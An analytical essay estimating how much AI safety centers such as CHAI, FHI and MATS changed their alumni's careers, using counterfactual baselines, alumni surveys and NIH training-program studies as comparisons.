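To find a center's effect on careers, we have to compare the jobs its people took with the jobs they would have taken without it. For any one kind of job, the effect is

N × (p1 − p0)

where N is the number of people who passed through the center and p1 is the share of them who took that kind of job. The last term, p0, is the share who would have taken it if the center had not existed or had not admitted them. The result is a number of people.

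A good alumni list gives N and p1. Nobody can observe p0, because it describes careers that never happened, so it has to be assumed or estimated from people who resemble the alumni. Of the four centers, only Berkeley's publishes enough to make the calculation practical.

### The calculation for Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists 22 alumni, five of them (23%) at frontier labs. If 10% of the 22 would have reached a frontier lab without CHAI, we would expect 2.2 of them there anyway, so CHAI added 2.8. If 20% would have, CHAI added only 0.6.

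On the same list, at least eight of the 22 have safety jobs of some kind. Five work at nonprofits, and Rohin Shah, Sam Toyer and Alex Turner (who has since resigned) are listed on lab teams concerned with safety or alignment. This count leaves out professors who study alignment, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

| Assumed p0 | Frontier-lab jobs added | Safety jobs added, anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | 6.9 |
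| 10% | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 30% | −1.6 | 1.4 |

All four baselines are assumptions, and the right one probably differs between the two columns. Frontier labs recruit heavily among people with doctorates in AI, whatever their views on safety. Safety jobs are a small part of the AI job market, so an ordinary graduate is much less likely to take one than to join a lab. If p0 is 20% for labs and 5% for safety, CHAI added about seven safety researchers but less than one lab employee. The negative number in the last row would mean that CHAI kept people out of the labs.

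With only 22 people, luck matters too. If CHAI had no effect and each person had a 10% chance of joining a frontier lab, five or more would still join one about 6% of the time. With a 20% chance each, that would happen almost half the time. Luck is a poor explanation for the safety jobs, because if each person had a 10% chance of taking one, eight or more would do so only about once in a thousand times. The main doubt about this estimate is whether 10% is close to right for the kind of person CHAI admitted.

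The formula gives a net effect, which can hide movement in both directions. CHAI may have led several people to join labs who wouldn't otherwise have gone, and led others, such as Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, to found nonprofits when they could have had lab jobs. The formula also ignores who else would have filled the same posts. If Google DeepMind had a fixed number of safety posts, someone else would have taken Shah's, and the field gained only the difference between Shah's work and what that person would have done in the post. Jan Leike said in 2018 that DeepMind couldn't find enough qualified safety researchers, so some posts might have stayed empty at that time.

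A small effect on many people can matter as much as a large effect on a few. If a summer at CHAI raised each of its 60 former interns' chances of a lab job by five percentage points, which is again an assumption, the internship added three people to the labs, slightly more than the 2.8 from the alumni list.

### What it means to remove a center

p0 also depends on what we imagine removing. If we remove only CHAI's name and grants, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel would still have been professors at Berkeley, and might have advised many of the same students on the same subjects. Hadfield-Menell was already working on alignment with them in the year the center opened. In that case p0 is high, and CHAI's effect is mostly what the extra money and colleagues made possible. If we also imagine that Russell never took up alignment, p0 is much lower, but then we are measuring Russell's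 influence as well as the center's.

The four centers' separate effects could add up to less than their joint effect, because some people could have gone to one center instead of another. For example, a student might have gone to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) if CHAI had turned them down, and to CHAI if FHI had. Closing either one would have changed little for this student, so each center's effect under the formula is about zero, but closing both might have sent the student into ordinary software work. Adding up the centers' alumni lists errs in the other direction, because it counts some people more than once.

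### What other new AI PhDs do

A baseline exists for a broader outcome, taking a job at any company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. Of the 442 new AI PhDs who went into industry, academia or government in 2024, 288 (65%) chose industry, 145 chose academia and nine chose government. Industry's share was 77% in 2022 and 70% for 2017 to 2024 combined, the years in which CHAI's PhD alumni with known departure dates left.

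Seven of CHAI's 15 PhD alumni, or 47%, work at companies. With a p0 of 70%, the formula gives 15 × (0.47 − 0.70), or about −3.5. CHAI's students seem to have gone into industry less often than other new AI PhDs. This might suggest that the center steered them away from it.

This conclusion depends on how the five people who work at safety nonprofits are classified. The survey's chart has no category for nonprofits, and counting these five as industry would raise CHAI's industry share to 80%, above the baseline. The survey also records what people did when they finished their degree, while CHAI lists current jobs. Jaime Fernandez Fisac, for example, worked at the self-driving car company Waymo before he became a professor at Princeton.

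The industry share helps us judge the baselines assumed for frontier labs. If 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, a p0 of 10% means that one in seven of those joins Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and a p0 of 20% means that two in seven do. One in seven seems high for 2017, when two of the three labs were small or did not yet exist. It is more believable for 2024, especially for graduates of a department as strong as Berkeley's. A careful estimate would therefore use a lower p0 for those who left early, instead of a single p0 for all 22 people.

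CHAI's later leavers went to frontier labs more often than its earlier leavers did. The share of all new AI PhDs who went into industry fell after 2022, so a general move into companies can't explain this. Growth at the frontier labs could explain it, if they were hiring people who would once have gone to other companies.

Other Berkeley students would make a better comparison group than graduates from all over North America. Stanford HAI counts 103 people who finished doctorates in AI software and related fields in North America in 2024, while about three people leave CHAI each year. UC Berkeley EECS, the department that houses CHAI, lists an exit survey in its graduate handbook as one of the steps of a degree. If the department asks departing students about their next jobs, it could compare CHAI's students with others who started in the same year and had equally well-known advisers. Abbeel's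 students with no connection to CHAI would be particularly useful, because he also advised some who had one.

### People who had already chosen the subject

Even an accurate Berkeley average would be too low a baseline for safety jobs, because many of CHAI's students cared about AI safety before the center did anything for them. Shah joined in the fourth year of his doctorate, after he had become convinced that building safe AI was important. Caroline Jeanmaire, who ran CHAI's partnerships, had already been an AI policy researcher at The Future Society, a think tank, where she helped organize international meetings on AI governance in Dubai. She is now doing a doctorate in public policy, continuing a career she began before she came to Berkeley.

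Daniel Filan is another example. In 2016, the year CHAI opened, he did alignment research with two others and Marcus Hutter, Leike's doctoral supervisor in Australia. They studied whether an advanced AI system would rewrite its own code to give itself easier goals, and concluded that it wouldn't if it judged the results of any change by its current goals.

The estimate of CHAI's effect depends heavily on how many alumni were already committed to safety. Suppose, using invented percentages, that six of the 22 alumni were already committed and had a 50% chance of a safety job without CHAI, while the other 16 had a 5% chance. We would then expect 3.8 safety jobs without CHAI, which means CHAI added 4.2. If 12 of the 22 were already committed, the expected number rises to 6.5 and CHAI's effect falls to 1.5. The alumni list would look the same in both cases.

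Although the centers attracted people who already cared about AI risk, they still had some effect, because caring about a subject isn't enough to get a job in it. At CHAI, Shah could spend the rest of his doctorate on alignment. Without CHAI, he might have taken an ordinary industry job and read about AI safety in the evenings. The center may have prepared people like him for work they already wanted to do.

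FHI's scholars program has a stronger selection problem because it rejected applicants whose reasoning ignored the long term. Comparing its scholars with typical Oxford postdocs would mostly measure what FHI selected for. The fair comparison is with people who had the same goals but didn't get in.

### Asking the people themselves

With no comparison group, one option is to ask alumni what a program did for them. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes 106 of them and counts how often alumni named each way the program had helped.

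| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The analysis concludes that connections and credentials matter most. This holds only if one adds up résumés, connections and references, because skill is the most common single answer. Combining the three seems reasonable, since they all help someone get a job without making them better at it. But a résumé line and a reference also partly reflect selection, since an employer may value them as proof that MATS chose the person.

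The survey can't supply a p0. The analysis treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact because alumni chose whether to respond, and successful and engaged ones are heavily overrepresented. Also, alumni who say that MATS strengthened their résumé haven't said whether they would have got the job without it.

An earlier survey by MATS came closer to measuring the counterfactual by asking alumni about timing. Ten percent said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. A center could have a similar effect on careers. Someone who would have joined a lab in 2024 might join in 2022 instead, and a 2026 list of where people work would not show the difference. Because AI changes so fast, two extra years at a lab could matter a good deal.

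What people would have done without a program also varies. In the MATS cohort of winter 2023–24, 48% of the 63 scholars were studying for a degree, according to the program's retrospective (MATS). Many of them could have continued their studies and might have reached the same jobs a little later.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy ran a more detailed survey that covered FHI, asking about 200 people what had drawn them into work on the long-term future. Many of them spent three hours or more on the questionnaire, which included several versions of the main question. But most of those invited already worked in the field or were interested in it, so the survey can show which organizations people remember as important but misses those who spent time at FHI and then lost interest. Leaders of some of the organizations in the questionnaire, including FHI, also advised on its design.

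### Doctors who trained during the Vietnam War

Medical research has better evidence, because funders have kept records on people they turned down. The study most relevant to the centers is about the Associate Training Program of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The program brought young doctors to the NIH campus near Washington for two or three years of supervised research. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) follows men who applied between 1965 and 1975 through the rest of their careers.

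They could do this because in 2015 an archivist found index cards that historians had thought lost. The cards named applicants who had reached the interview stage but not entered the program, so the economists had 1,146 of these doctors as well as 1,929 who attended.

After training, 69% of attendees took a research job, compared with 46% of non-attendees. Selection explained part of this gap of 23 percentage points, since attendees had published more and come from stronger medical schools. When the economists gave extra weight to people in each group who resembled the other group, the gap fell to about 17 points, so recorded differences explained roughly a quarter of it. The adjustment made more difference for later output, reducing most effects by 25% to 50%.

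The final choice among interviewed applicants seems to have been partly arbitrary. NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary from the economics institute that issued the study, attributes it more to the unpredictability of interviews than to hidden signs of talent. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got in because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. Still, interviewers may have noticed ability or ambition that the files didn't record. Azoulay and colleagues calculated that such unrecorded differences would have to matter more than all the recorded ones to explain the whole effect.

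Anthony Fauci, who went on to run the NIH's infectious disease institute, said the program "did not help [my career], it made it", and that without it he would probably have been practicing medicine in Manhattan. Like the MATS responses, this is one successful person's guess about what would have happened otherwise, but in this case the comparison with unsuccessful applicants supports it.

The comparison between the NIH and CHAI fits best for safety jobs. A doctor who didn't train at the NIH could go into private practice, and an AI PhD who never comes across a safety group can take an ordinary industry job. A few years at the NIH or in a safety group might lead someone to give up the usual career.

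But the NIH's applicants had a reason to apply that was unrelated to research, because serving there counted as military service and kept them out of Vietnam. By 1971 perhaps 80% of eligible graduates applied, up from about 20% in 1963, and many of them had never planned on a research career. The centers attracted people who already wanted to work on AI risk, so I expect they had a smaller effect on careers than the NIH did.

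The NIH program's effect on output was also weaker for those who applied near the end of the period. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that doctors who didn't get in could by then find good research training elsewhere. Something similar has probably happened in AI safety since about 2021. Someone CHAI turns away can now try MATS, GovAI or ERA, which raises p0 and lowers the center's effect even if its teaching hasn't gotten worse.

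### Comparing near misses

Economists usually study a selective award by comparing people just above the cutoff with people just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose a funder scores ten applicants and has money for four. The fourth and fifth are probably about equally good, but only the fourth gets the award. With enough such cases, any later difference between the two groups should be due to the award.

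*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied this method to applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. Winning a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. A simpler regression gave about the same estimate, so selection near the cutoff may not have distorted the comparison much.

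*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same fellowships, casts doubt on the method. In interviews, NIH staff said that officials also weighed each institute's priorities after reviewers had scored the applications. Between 1996 and 2008, about one application in eight got a decision that didn't match its score. Officials therefore had reasons beyond the score for funding applicants just below the cutoff, so the groups on either side of it were no longer comparable.

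Heggeness and colleagues instead matched fellowship winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. Among all applicants, 19.2% of winners and 8.8% of the others later won a major independent research grant, a gap of 10.4 percentage points. Leaving out the weakest applications and some small institutes reduced the gap to 8.2 points, and matching reduced it to between 2.6 and 4.6, so more than half of the original gap came from differences that existed before anyone received a fellowship.

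In the two matched comparisons of career outcomes, between a quarter and three-quarters of the raw gap remained, which gives a rough idea of how much to discount Berkeley's figures. If the same were true of CHAI, then with a p0 of 10% the center would have added between 0.7 and 2.1 people at frontier labs and between 1.5 and 4.3 in safety jobs. The true numbers could easily be lower, because both medical studies drew their comparison groups from unsuccessful applicants, who resemble the winners much more closely than ordinary graduates resemble CHAI's students.

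A cutoff study at the centers would need the scores or rankings of everyone who reached the last round, a rule that the selectors mostly followed, and the later jobs of the people they rejected. FHI used a trial task and interviews, so its selectors may have left usable rankings, if anyone kept the files. CHAI's doctoral students are harder to study this way because they apply to a department, and individual professors have a large say in admissions. Its interns would be easier to study, since there are more of them and CHAI chooses them itself.

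The small number of people would still be a problem. A study would need about 125 people on each side of the line to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 23% in the share joining frontier labs. CHAI has 22 listed alumni, and FHI's first two cohorts had 19 scholars. Detecting a rise from 10% to 36% in the share taking safety jobs would require only about 40 people on each side. But more than 10% of rejected finalists would probably find safety jobs anyway, which would raise the number needed.

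The newer fellowships could provide better evidence. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and used automated scoring to choose roughly 600 for the final stage. Comparing applicants on either side of that cutoff would have limited use, because only about 120 of the 600 got offers, and someone who barely made the 600 probably had little chance of getting one. The mentors' rankings are more promising. Each mentor or group of mentors ranked the remaining applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. Comparing the last person to get an offer with the first who didn't, across up to 100 mentors, could give a reasonable sample after two cohorts.

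Some people on the waiting list would later get a place or do another fellowship instead. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next best option, which is what a funder choosing between programs needs to know. It would not show what would happen if all such programs disappeared.

### People and papers

The centers also published their work, and a lab can read a paper without hiring its author. If placing people had its own influence, it must have come through things that are hard to put in a paper, such as judgment about which problems matter, the trust of colleagues, contacts, and unwritten knowledge.

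Influence through publication is sometimes easy to tell apart from personal influence. Major developers didn't need to employ Owain Evans to use the published test of truthfulness that he helped create at FHI. Andrew Critch influenced Turner personally, by helping persuade him to switch to experiments, and this changed what Turner worked on for years afterwards.

The NIH study offers indirect evidence that being at an institution has an effect beyond that of reading its research. Rejected applicants could still read the agency's papers, but 20% of the average attendee's later articles were in basic science, compared with 10% for non-attendees who published. Attendees also did more work linking the laboratory to the treatment of patients, a style the NIH was known for. These differences remained after the economists adjusted for the doctors' earlier records, though some attendees may have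 leaned toward laboratory work from the start. The economists suspected that skills and a strong network both contributed, but they did not test either explanation.

A paper's effect is much harder to separate from the effect of someone's move when that person also wrote the paper. Toyer helped publish *Tensor Trust*, with its benchmarks for prompt injection, in 2023 and joined OpenAI in 2024. If OpenAI was already using the benchmarks before he arrived, the paper was enough. If it started afterwards, he may have been the reason, or OpenAI may have hired him because it had already decided to work on the problem. In Miles Brundage's case, working on a publication with OpenAI's staff may have led to his job there.

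Co-authored work might allow a partial test. Dragan took a post at Google DeepMind while Russell stayed at Berkeley. One could take papers she wrote with CHAI's students, find similar ones Russell wrote without her, and count how often Google DeepMind's researchers cited each group before and after she arrived. If citations rose only for her papers, her presence probably mattered. Other labs' citations would show whether the subject had become more popular. The test would miss ideas that engineers use without publishing, which may be most ideas.

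There may also be no correct way to divide the credit between a paper and the person who wrote it. Suppose a government institute has a 10% chance of adopting an idea if its staff only read the paper, a 10% chance if it only hires the researcher, and a 40% chance if it does both. Half of that 40% comes from the combination. Jade Leung's work at the AI Security Institute could be like this, since officials may have trusted a paper she co-wrote on testing models more because she worked with them. Decisions on which she had published nothing, such as which researchers the institute hired, would be better evidence of influence through people alone.
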